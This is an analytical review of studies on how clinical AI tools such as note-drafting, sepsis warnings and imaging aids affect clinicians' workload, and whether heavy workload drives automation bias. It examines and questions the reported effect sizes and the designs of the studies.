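| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | 3 | −0.35 points | −0.58 to −0.12 |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 |

The first four rows are in standard deviations (SD) because the studies used scales of different lengths. If clinicians' ratings had an SD of 20 points on a 100-point scale, a difference of −1.29 would be a fall of about 26 points.

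The estimates for mental demand and effort are identical, so the results don't show that these tools save effort but not thinking. The interval for mental demand includes zero and the one for effort doesn't, because the two studies' results differed more on mental demand, which made its interval wider. All the two-study intervals are also wide because Gong and colleagues used a cautious method, which multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96 when there are only two studies. The conventional method would have given an interval of −1.65 to −0.93 for mental demand, which is far narrower than two studies can justify.

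All three workload rows draw on the same two studies, which both tested the same product, Abridge. Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and Stults and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at Sutter Health, which has invested in Abridge. Both studies compared ratings from before and after the tool was introduced, without a control group. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for effort, low for temporal demand and very low for mental demand. Elsewhere they rate it as moderate for cognitive workload as a whole, which seems too high.

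The pooled results also leave out the frustration and performance scales. In the earlier example, the doctor who accepted alerts uneasily reported a problem only on those two scales.

The burnout result applies to the average hospital. For a new hospital, Gong and colleagues give a *prediction interval* for the odds ratio of 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout there could almost disappear or become much more common. The interval is this wide mostly because there are only three studies. One of the three studies in the work exhaustion pool tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, although Gong and colleagues state that they pooled only ambient documentation.

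### How big is the fall?

Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, report one of the largest workload reductions outside a simulator. Forty clinicians each chose two comparable clinic sessions and used Abridge in one and their usual method in the other, in random order. They rated mental demand, temporal demand and effort after each session. The three ratings added up to 221.2 out of 300 with the usual method and 118.2 with Abridge.

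Hudson and colleagues describe this as a difference of 60.7%. Gong and colleagues repeat the figure as a reduction, but in another passage they give 46.6%. The second figure is the correct one for a reduction:

(221.2 − 118.2) / 221.2 = 46.6%

Dividing the same 103 points by the average of the two scores, 169.7, gives 60.7%. That is a reasonable way to compare two values when neither is the starting point, but here the score for the usual method is the starting point. The percentages for the separate scales have the same problem. Mental demand fell from 74.0 to 37.9, a reduction of 49%, not the 64.6% given in the article.

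A fall of nearly half is still large, and the random order guards against practice effects. But the clinicians knew which method they were using, they tried each one for a single session, and the company's chief clinical officer co-wrote the article.

Other results are hard to compare because the studies added up their scales differently. Gong and colleagues say that note-drafting tools lowered workload by 14 to 40 points out of 100. The upper end seems to come from Lukac and colleagues, who randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two drafting tools or to usual care. Their physicians' scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. But they used the Physician Task Load, which normally runs from 0 to 400. If theirs did too, the reductions were only about ten and eight points out of 100:

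| Study | Design | Reported change | Probable range | Fall out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX Copilot | Randomised, with a control group | −39.9 | 0–400 | 10 |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomised, with a control group | −31.7 | 0–400 | 8 |
| Hudson and colleagues | Each clinician used both methods | 221.2 to 118.2 | 0–300 | 34 |
| Shah and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | −24.4 | 0–100 | 24 |
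| Nawaz and colleagues | Simulation with eight psychiatrists | 461.3 to 25.0 | 0–600 | 73 |

The study with a control group therefore found the smallest falls, close to the ten points that Gong and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters. Part of the gap comes from its questionnaire, the Physician Task Load, which includes physical demand. A drafting tool can hardly change physical demand, and if that rating stayed the same, the other three fell by 13 and 11 points on average. Those falls are still less than half the fall that Hudson and colleagues found on three similar scales.

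The psychiatrists' result is the least believable. A total of 25 out of 600 is an average of about four out of 100, which is lower than any score in Grier's collection. The psychiatrists may have rated only the small amount of writing they still had to do, or they may have been very impressed with the tool.

### Warnings, scans and guidance

Kandaswamy and colleagues studied an AI model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a children's emergency department. According to Gong and colleagues, the average NASA-TLX score among 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57. The staff rated their trust in the model at 3.8 out of 5, so they did not dismiss it.

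Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*, observed radiologists before and after their department introduced AI to help them find tumours on prostate MRI scans. The radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly. *The impact of AI-based detection aid on radiologists' workload may be limited*, a trade summary of the study, gives the average time per case as 16.99 minutes in 50 cases before the change and 18.77 minutes in 41 cases afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest change in workload in either direction. Gong and colleagues report a significant increase from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, which seems to apply only to complex cases.

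Two other decision aids appear to have lowered workload. Sanderson and colleagues had 44 doctors and nurses make decisions about massive blood transfusions in a simulation, and their average workload score was 57.1 with a computer aid and 64.5 with paper guidance. Richardson and colleagues used a simulation to test a mobile guide to treating children on 32 physicians. Gong and colleagues list mental demand ratings of 6.34 with the guide and 11.8 without it, but also write that the guide did not lower mental workload. The ratings are probably better evidence than that statement, though the contradiction leaves some doubt.

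*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* examines Limbic Access, a chatbot that people seeking therapy use before they meet a clinician. It asks about their symptoms, chooses further questionnaires according to their answers, and sends the clinician a report with the patient's level of risk and most likely problems. On a scale from 0 to 6, 131 clinicians in nine English services rated their cognitive load at 3.9 without the report and 3.5 with it, which is a fall from 65 to 58 on a 100-point scale.

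Clinicians found assessments with the report less mentally demanding, less rushed and less unpleasant, but their ratings of how hard they worked did not differ significantly. They may have spent the effort they saved on other parts of the assessment. They reported feeling better prepared and more able to finish on time.

Without the chatbot, clinicians often received only administrative details and a short free-text description, so a good paper form might have produced some of the same relief. Patients also chose how to enter the service, and those who refer themselves through a chatbot may have simpler problems than those referred by a doctor. The clinicians gave both ratings in one sitting, from memory of the previous 30 days, and always rated the assessments with AI first. At least one author is affiliated with Limbic, which makes the tool.

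### Why some tools add work

Gong and colleagues suggest that the effect on workload depends on whether a tool generates a draft or pushes an alert or flag for the clinician to verify. This fits the results for the notes, the sepsis warnings and the MRI scans. It fits less well with the transfusion aid and the children's treatment guide, which also support decisions but seem to have reduced workload.

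A better explanation may be that tools lower workload when they take over work the professional would otherwise have done. A doctor has to write a note after every visit, so an AI draft replaces some of that writing. A team treating severe bleeding has to follow a protocol anyway, and a computer can save them looking it up on paper. The mental-health report replaces questions the clinician would have asked during the appointment. But a nurse who gets a sepsis warning about a child with an ordinary fever has to consider sepsis, which she might not have done otherwise, on top of all her other work.

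The rarity of the condition makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 children visit the department and ten have sepsis. The model detects nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 children. Staff receive about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. Each false warning requires a decision and possibly another examination, and staff still have to provide all the usual care. The hospital may well think detecting nine cases is worth 50 false alarms, but staff will still feel the extra load.

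Workload probably also depends on how hard the AI's output is to check. A doctor who reads an AI's draft note on a conversation she has just had can compare it with her memory of what the patient said. A radiologist who sees a mark on a scan has to look at that part again, and if she disagrees, she has to decide whether she or the software is mistaken. Checking the mark takes the same skill as reading the scan. If she still has to read the whole scan, the marks can only add to her work, even when they help her find more tumours.

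Timing may also affect workload. The mental-health clinician can read her report when preparing for the appointment, but a warning usually arrives while the nurse is doing something else. Two sepsis models with the same accuracy could therefore produce different workloads if one interrupted staff and the other added a note to the next scheduled check.

These explanations rest on very few studies, and the study settings could also explain the difference in workload. Both decision aids that lowered workload were tested in single simulated sessions, while the sepsis and MRI studies took place in real departments over months. People in a simulation have no other patients waiting and have not dealt with a long run of false alarms. A fair test would compare two tools in the same department, for example one that replaces the staff's existing sepsis checklist and one that adds warnings to it.

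### How far can we trust the ratings?

Most of the evidence for note-drafting tools comes from studies without a control group, in which volunteers who knew they were using AI rated their workload before and after they started. People may volunteer when their paperwork is especially bad, and their ratings would then probably improve anyway. Those who dislike the tool may stop using it and ignore the second survey. Those who asked for it may want to justify their employer's purchase. Practice alone can also lower ratings, as it seems to have done in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

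Such surveys are difficult to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examined the introduction of Abridge in 14 emergency departments of one American health system. The average of three NASA-TLX ratings fell from 72.1 to 31.9, but of the 329 clinicians invited, only 25 answered the first survey and 15 the second. The survey was anonymous, and the two groups seem to have been mostly different people. All 15 in the second group used the tool, although only about half of the department's clinicians did.

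Another reason for doubt is that, according to usage records, the typical user let the tool draft only 16% of her notes. If her rating covered all her notes and the workload of the other 84% stayed the same, the workload of the AI-assisted notes would have had to fall by about 250 points, on a scale that ends at 100, to lower the average by 40. The respondents must therefore have been unusually heavy users, or rated only the notes that the tool drafted, or expressed general approval of the tool. Kashiouris and colleagues call their result "suggestive rather than definitive".

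Other studies had better response rates, but selection bias could still have affected their results. In the largest study in the review, You and colleagues enrolled 1,430 clinicians. Their finding that burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% comes from 265 clinicians at one of the two centres, who completed surveys before they started and 42 days later. If the clinicians who didn't answer were more often disappointed or too busy, the true fall was smaller.

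The note-drafting studies were also short, typically lasting eight to 12 weeks, when the tool is still new and managers have not yet adjusted to it. If a clinic later uses the time saved to schedule more patients, a doctor's workload could return to its old level even though each note remains easier to write. Clinicians may also become faster at correcting drafts, so the studies could either overstate or understate the long-term reduction in workload.

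For their review, Gong and colleagues read 309 full reports and excluded 277 for incomplete data. If researchers report disappointing results less completely than good ones, the remaining studies will be too favourable. The review also left out one deployment to thousands of clinicians because it had used its own satisfaction survey instead of a validated questionnaire. That was reasonable, but it means the pooled results omit most of what hospitals know from using these tools.

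The fall in workload may still be real. The randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues also found one, and a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, found lower scores on a measure of exhaustion and detachment among 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. However, participants in both trials knew whether they had the tool. On present evidence, a modest reduction seems likely for clinicians who want to use a drafting tool, but the reductions of 30 or 40 points are probably exaggerated.

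### Has the work moved from writing to checking?

Gong and colleagues use the term *verification burden* for the mental cost of reviewing AI output and reconciling it with one's own judgement. They suggest that AI turns clinicians from authors into supervisors, so checking may replace some of the work that the tool removes. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest the same about their emergency departments. This is plausible, but none of the 21 studies in the review measured verification burden or automation bias with a validated instrument.

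An invented example shows why the total workload can't settle the matter. These are the minutes that a doctor might spend on one note:

| Situation | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| With the tool, reading the draft carefully | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| With the tool, barely reading the draft | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| With the tool, correcting a poor draft | 1 | 9 | 10 |

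In the second row, the doctor writes less, checks more and does less work overall. In the third, total work falls a great deal because the doctor has almost stopped checking. A hospital that records only the total would consider the third row the greatest success. The ratings so far suggest that the fourth row is not the usual experience with drafting tools, but they can't distinguish the second from the third.

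Computer logs from the emergency departments come closest to a direct measure of workload. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in an AI-assisted note than in an ordinary one. But when Kashiouris and colleagues compared each of 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes, they found no significant difference in active editing time. The median difference was ten seconds, with an interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more. The clinicians may have typed less in a similar amount of time because they spent more of it reading.

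The definition of editing time makes this hard to conclude. Editing time starts at the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft exists, so it excludes the time a clinician takes to compose an ordinary note, which the tool may have reduced. It also excludes any reading she does before she touches an AI draft, and it stops counting after 60 seconds without activity. A clinician who reads a long draft with her hands off the keyboard can therefore appear to have spent little time on it. The researchers also removed notes that had text but zero editing time as implausible, which could have excluded AI drafts that clinicians signed without changing a word.

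If reading and judging had replaced typing, we would expect mental demand to fall less than temporal demand. In the emergency departments, mental demand fell by 55% and temporal demand by 57%. In Hudson and colleagues' study, mental demand fell by 49% and temporal demand by 44%. The ratings therefore show no clear sign of a shift from typing to checking. This is weak evidence, because people who like a tool may rate every kind of demand lower, which would hide such a shift.

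To detect the shift, a study would need to measure writing and checking separately, with and without the tool. It could log how long each draft stays on the screen, including the time before the first keystroke. A clinician who signs a 400-word draft ten seconds after opening it can't have read it all. Participants could also rate the mental demand of writing and checking on separate items. In a simulated clinic, the researchers could put errors into some drafts, such as a wrong dose or an omitted allergy, and count how many the clinicians correct.

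If reviewing took longer and felt harder than before, and clinicians corrected most of the errors, the work would have shifted to checking. If they reviewed quickly and left most of the errors in the drafts they signed, the lower workload would partly reflect checking they no longer did. The researchers should repeat the measurements after several months, because a clinician may read her first 50 drafts much more carefully than her next 500.

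Kashiouris and colleagues found text copied from earlier records in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of ordinary ones, but they did not assess whether the notes were accurate. Copied text can carry old mistakes forward, so the lower rate may be an improvement in quality. It also gives clinicians less old material to check, though a drafting tool can introduce new mistakes.

### Expected and experienced savings

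People's expectations of AI may influence how much relief they report. *The efficiency-gain illusion* compares what people predict with what they experience. One group of 600 American adults predicted the time and effort that short tasks would take, alone or with help. Another group of 1,001 did the tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a chatbot. The tasks included adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on NASA-TLX items:

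| | Predicted | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted the effort of using AI almost perfectly but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it. They predicted the time the tasks would take without AI fairly well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. AI saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were ten seconds slower.

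The tendency to overestimate the effort of unaided work may also affect surveys like the mental-health one, in which clinicians judge both conditions from memory. A clinician who remembers working without the tool as harder than it was will overestimate how much effort the tool saves. This is only a possibility, because the tendency was found in predictions rather than memories, but asking for ratings immediately after each session would avoid the problem.

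The experiment also shows that work can feel easier without taking less time. People with AI spent 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading and using the replies, so they had replaced most of the original task with two others that they found less effortful. The same may be true of the emergency clinicians, who typed less but edited for just as long.

When people could choose whether to use the chatbot, however, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). They may have turned to AI for tasks they found hard. This is a problem for any study in which clinicians choose which notes or patients to use AI for, because the difficulty of the case then influences both whether they use AI and how they rate their workload.

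Experience with AI did not correct the expectations. In a third group, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, while those who had started alone chose it for 27.7%. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. Two tasks are little experience, and a doctor who has used a drafting tool for a year should know more about it, but clinicians' enthusiasm after a few weeks is not good evidence that the tool saves them time.

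The participants had nothing at stake and needed no expertise to recognise a good answer, so we can learn little about professional work from the size of these savings. But the gap between expected and actual savings seems to occur among professionals too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* cites Becker and colleagues, who found that AI slowed experienced software developers down by 19%, contrary to expectations. Their study measured time, not workload, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so it can't show whether programming with AI feels easier today.

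The clinical results may help predict how AI will affect workload in other professions. A lawyer who gets an AI summary of a meeting she attended is like the doctor with a drafted note, and her workload will probably fall. If the AI gives her a memo citing 20 cases she has never read, she can check it only by opening the cases, and her workload will depend on how many she opens. A tax official whose software flags suspicious returns is closer to the nurse with the sepsis warnings. He should expect more work unless the flagged returns replace some he would otherwise have examined.

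## Does a heavy workload make people defer to AI advice, or does deferring make the work feel light?

Workload and deference can each affect the other. A nurse with too many patients may accept an AI's sepsis warning because she has no time to question it. A doctor who stops reading the notes that an AI drafts for her may find her job easier. Something else, such as a difficult patient, may also affect both workload and deference.

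### Three explanations

Under the *overload* explanation, the task demands so much that the person has no capacity left to check the advice. Under the *saved effort* explanation, she accepts the advice for some other reason, such as habit, and then rates her workload lower because she skipped the work of checking. Under the *common cause* explanation, workload and deference do not affect each other, and a factor such as difficulty, expertise or trust influences both.

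| Explanation | Expected workload when a person defers | Expected result of making the task heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | High, at least until she accepts the advice | More deference |
| Saved effort | Low, once she has finished | No particular change in deference |
| Common cause | High or low, depending on the cause | More deference only if the change also alters the cause |

A common cause of workload and deference can produce the same correlation as either of the other explanations. A difficult case takes more work and makes wrong advice harder to recognise, so workload ratings and deference rise together, as the overload explanation predicts. Trust produces the opposite correlation, because a doctor who trusts the program worries less and questions it less. A correlation in either direction is therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

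### The case for overload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research that provides much of the case that overload makes people defer. That research found that competing tasks make people complacent about automation. But competing tasks change a person's priorities as well as her spare capacity. If the automation has worked for an hour and the other tasks will fail without her, looking away from the automation may be sensible. She could still check it if something gave her a reason to.

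Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned the common view that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. They searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, of which they kept 40, including six from health care. The review covered only tasks that people could also have done by hand and in which they could have verified the automation's output. Lyell and Coiera then rated how complex that verification was.

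People who had only one task also showed automation bias. They were typically diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the automation's output was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias seems to depend on how much cognitive load people experience when making a decision, and suggested reducing that load.

The review links automation bias more convincingly to hard-to-verify tasks than to overload. A complex check may exceed a person's capacity, but it may also require knowledge she lacks, or take so long that she decides it isn't worth doing. The tasks in the 40 studies also differed in many ways besides complexity. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than without it.

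An experiment that changes the demands within a single task gives better evidence. In one such experiment, by Padmakumar and colleagues, developers handed more of their work to AI when they had one hour instead of four. That supports the idea that pressure increases reliance, but it doesn't show that the developers with less time accepted more mistakes.

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, did measure whether people accepted wrong advice. They showed 34 people 240 images of things such as boats, dogs and chairs, with varying amounts of visual noise. Participants had six seconds to choose among four answers. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right for 80% of the images, and chose again. For half the images, a heatmap also showed which areas had influenced the AI.

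The researchers did not ask for workload ratings. They recorded the participants' EEG and calculated

workload index = theta power at the front of the head / alpha power towards the back

Theta is a slower brain rhythm than alpha. As a task gets harder, theta usually strengthens and alpha weakens, so the index rises. An algorithm used the index to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload. Its sorting matched the researchers' classification for 79% of the easy and hard images.

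People resisted wrong advice much less often on high-workload decisions (odds ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). At that ratio, someone who resisted it 80% of the time on low-workload decisions would resist it 29% of the time on high-workload ones. People were not significantly more likely to switch to right advice on high-workload decisions, so they were worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The heatmaps made no significant difference.

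This is good evidence that saved effort doesn't fully explain the link between workload and deference. Zhang and colleagues measured workload during the initial decision, before the AI's answer appeared, so accepting the answer can't have lowered the measurement. They also allowed for differences between participants, so the link isn't simply due to some people finding everything hard and following every suggestion.

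Difficulty could still cause both the heavy workload and the deference. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a chair finds the decision demanding and has no grounds for rejecting the answer "bottle". More time or fewer distractions might not help her. Unlike the prescribing doctor, participants had nothing to look up, so the experiment is about judging advice by re-examining the same evidence, not about making the effort to consult a reference.

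The way the researchers counted over-reliance also exaggerates the effect. Sometimes a person and the AI gave different wrong answers. The researchers counted the case as over-reliance if the person switched to the AI's answer, but left it out if the person didn't switch. Such cases are more common with hard images, because people make more mistakes on them.

Suppose a person keeps her own answer half the time, whatever the image. With 20 easy images and wrong advice, she is right at first on all 20 and keeps ten of those answers, so her score is 10/20, or 50%. With 20 hard images, she is right at first on only ten and keeps five. She also switches from five of her ten wrong answers to the AI's, and these switches count in the total, so her score falls to 5/15, or 33%, although her behaviour has not changed. The odds ratio in this example is 0.5, so the counting method probably explains some,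 but not all, of the much larger effect that Zhang and colleagues found.

### What happened when medical students had more to check

Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment supports a different conclusion. They reported it in three papers, on errors (2017), cognitive load (2018) and checking (2019). The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. Correct alerts flagged the one dangerous drug in each scenario, while incorrect alerts flagged a safe one instead.

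The researchers varied the demands of the task by changing how much there was to check. The short scenarios had three medicines and three other facts that might rule one of them out, such as an allergy or a test result. The long ones had eight medicines and nine such facts. These are the shares of students who made each error, from the 2017 paper by Lyell and colleagues:

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
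|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, short scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, long scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld the safe drug, short scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Withheld the safe drug, long scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

The quality of the alerts affected errors far more than the length of the scenario did. When the alerts were incorrect, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the long scenarios, though these differences could be due to chance. For omission errors, the reported p-value of 0.46 implies an interval of very roughly 14 percentage points fewer to six points more, so a small increase in the long scenarios is possible but a large one is unlikely.

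The students may have had good reason to rely on the alerts. Counting both kinds of error across all the scenarios, students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. If students behaved the same way with a more accurate program, alerts that were right in more than two thirds of scenarios would reduce total errors. A student who believed the researchers' claim that the alerts were highly accurate could therefore expect to make fewer errors by deferring than by working without alerts.

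The 2018 paper *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* tested whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. As Lyell and colleagues summarised it a year later, students found the long scenarios significantly more demanding, so the longer scenarios did increase load. But students who made omission errors reported lower cognitive load than those who didn't. This difference was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it wasn't necessarily large. Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who didn't.

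This is a problem for the overload explanation, because raising the load did not produce more errors, and the students who missed the dangerous drug reported a lower load. Lyell and colleagues interpreted the lower load as a sign that these students had devoted fewer mental resources to the task.

### What the students looked up

In Lyell and colleagues' 2019 paper, students who opened any drug reference spent 34% of their task time reading references when they had no alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with incorrect ones. The alerts seem to have replaced some of the students' own checking.

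The drop to 18% is not necessarily bad. A correct alert named the dangerous drug and linked to its reference page, so a student could confirm the problem without reading about every medicine on the list. Students opened that page about as often with correct alerts as without alerts, but significantly less often with incorrect ones. The alerts therefore influenced where students looked as well as how long, and an incorrect alert directed their attention to the wrong drug.

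Students who opened the relevant page made fewer errors in most of the comparisons, but reading time was less closely related to errors. Those who missed the dangerous drug spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. That difference is 12 seconds in a typical long scenario, which took about five and a half minutes. Students who accepted false alerts spent 23.6% of their time on references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. Of the students who opened the page contradicting a false alert, 46% still withheld the safe drug.

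The logs also contain some support for overload. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references in short scenarios and 19.5% in long ones, which Lyell and colleagues suggest may have been a way to manage the extra work. Multiplying these shares by the median task times gives roughly 55 seconds of reading in a short scenario and 63 seconds in a long one. Long scenarios had eight medicines instead of three, so students seem to have spent about eight seconds reading about each medicine instead of 18.

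Yet this less thorough checking did not lead to more errors, and students were about as likely to open the page for the dangerous drug in long scenarios as in short ones. Lyell and colleagues suggest that both versions may already have been complex enough to trigger automation bias, so adding complexity made no difference. This is possible, but it is an after-the-fact account of a result that the overload explanation did not predict, and testing it would take an experiment with much simpler scenarios.

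### Why did the students who missed the error feel less loaded?

The obvious explanation is that deferring saves effort. A student who sees no alert for a drug and moves on doesn't have to open the drug's page, read it and compare it with the patient's record, so she rates her workload lower.

But students who made errors without any alerts also showed signs of lower effort, though less strongly. They had no advice to defer to, so at least part of the pattern must have another cause. Some students may have taken the exercise less seriously. Of the 120 students, 34 opened a reference in every scenario and 11 never opened one. Stable differences between students accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading references.

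Lack of knowledge is another possible cause. A student who doesn't realise that failing kidneys make a drug dangerous has no reason to look the drug up, and the case seems easy to her. She would then rate the workload as low because she missed the problem, whether or not she relied on the program.

The saved effort explanation also has to account for the commission errors, which did not go with lower load. Perhaps a false alert creates some work even for a student who accepts it, because she has to read it and remove the prescription, while a missing alert gives her nothing to do. The experiment can't settle this, because students could make both errors in each scenario with incorrect alerts. A student who investigated the false alert carefully but never thought about the dangerous drug would have avoided a commission error and made an omission error, with the same cognitive load for both.

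The experiment has other limits as a guide to hospitals. The students had no deadline and no other patients, so they never faced the overload that a second emergency might cause. Some were interrupted, but the interruptions made no clear difference to their errors. Because the participants were students, they had fairly similar levels of experience, which helps the comparison but doesn't show how senior doctors would behave. The alerts were short, fixed warnings, and a chatbot that gives reasons for its recommendation might be harder to dismiss.

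The researchers randomised the alerts and the length of the scenarios, but they couldn't randomise who made errors. We can therefore conclude that incorrect alerts cause errors, but only that errors correlate with low load.

### Demand and effort

Lyell and Coiera's review links automation bias with high cognitive load, while the prescribing experiment links omission errors with low load. These findings can both be right because the two studies measured different things. Lyell and Coiera rated how much work it would take to verify the automation, which is a demand of the task. The students in the experiment reported the load they experienced, which also depended on how much of that work they chose to do.

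An invented example shows how one rating can mix the two. A doctor judges 100 cases on quiet days and 100 on busy days. Her rating starts at 40 on a quiet day and 55 on a busy one, and checking the AI's advice adds 20. She checks 80 of the quiet cases but has time for only 40 of the busy ones:

| | Cases she checked | Rating | Cases in which she deferred | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
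| Busy days | 40 | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| All days | 120 | 65 on average | 80 | 51 on average |

In this example, overload does reduce checking, since the doctor checks half as often on busy days. Yet the average workload rating is 14 points lower for cases where she deferred than for cases she checked. A researcher who had only the ratings and the record of checks would conclude that deference is associated with light work, and might recommend giving the doctor more to do.

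The ratings also understate how much busier she was. Her average rating rose by seven points, from 56 on quiet days to 63 on busy days, although the demands rose by 15. She offset the other eight points by skipping checks. If she had stopped checking altogether on busy days, her average on those days would have been 55, slightly below her quiet-day average.

The example shows only that a low rating given after the work is finished can't rule out overload. The 2018 result is therefore weaker evidence against the overload explanation than the steady error rates in the 2017 paper. The example doesn't show that the medical students were overloaded. If they had been overloaded as in the example, their errors should have increased in the longer scenarios, but they did not.

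### Expertise and trust

Expertise can make workload look more important than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

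| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital with a reliable system would hardly notice the difference between them. But wrong suggestions misled the very experienced radiologists much less often, and these radiologists presumably also find an ordinary mammogram less demanding to read. In a department with both beginners and experts, those who rate their workload higher would therefore follow wrong advice more often, even if workload didn't affect anyone's decisions.

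But experts do not always have less work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, use an AI coding agent for half an hour. Their task, which a large software company had used in hiring, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, while the novices more often delegated decisions to it and reviewed the results superficially.

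The data did not record who had actually left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from certain columns and then used the same columns to predict it. The resulting accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless because the model was given the data used to create the answer. Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models contained this mistake.

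People who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more trust in the agent reported lower cognitive load, greater confidence and more satisfaction, yet reviewers did not rate their work more highly. We would expect this pattern if trust led people both to delegate and to report lower load. Trusting participants would then feel less loaded from the start, so their low ratings would not be evidence that their work was sound.

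Ma and colleagues rightly treat their findings as hypotheses for later research. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to reach statistical significance, so they could easily have missed a real relationship between trust and quality. Participants also rated their cognitive load only after two further tasks without AI, which may have influenced the ratings. The researchers measured trust before the task, so an easy session could not have produced it, but they did not assign trust at random, and people who trust AI may also be more relaxed about work in general.

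Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, while the delegation researchers observed was closely related to both completion and understanding. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace observing what people do with the output.

Doctors can also follow wrong advice from a language model when they have been warned about it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, one trial gave physicians training in AI and let them decide whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six diagnostic cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% among physicians whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases, compared with 84.9% among those with error-free suggestions. The errors lowered accuracy, but the comparison can't show whether the physicians were too busy to check, wanted to save effort or trusted the system, because any of these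 would lower accuracy.

### When people have to take back control

Studies of automation that fails partway through a task offer another test, because researchers can collect a workload rating before each failure and see whether it predicts what the person does next. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for half of the students and only highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict for the other half. In both groups it handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly, and the students had to notice and resolve the other six.

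Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated her workload above her own average, she then resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. This within-person result fits overload, and how she handled the failure can't have affected the ratings, because she gave them beforehand. But the researchers did not manipulate workload directly, so something else, such as complicated traffic, could have raised the rating and also made the next conflict harder to see.

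The same team's earlier study, which used the more highly automated version, found no effect of workload. The results for trust also differed. Students whose trust rose above their own average responded to failures more slowly in the earlier study but resolved more of the missed conflicts in the later one. One finding is about speed and the other about success, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a designer would get opposite impressions from them of whether rising trust is a warning sign.

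Chance may explain some of the inconsistency. The later study examined four ratings, compared each with the person's own average and with other people's, and related them to two outcomes. That makes 16 possible relationships, not counting interactions, so one false positive would be unsurprising. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research because different ratings have predicted performance in different studies.

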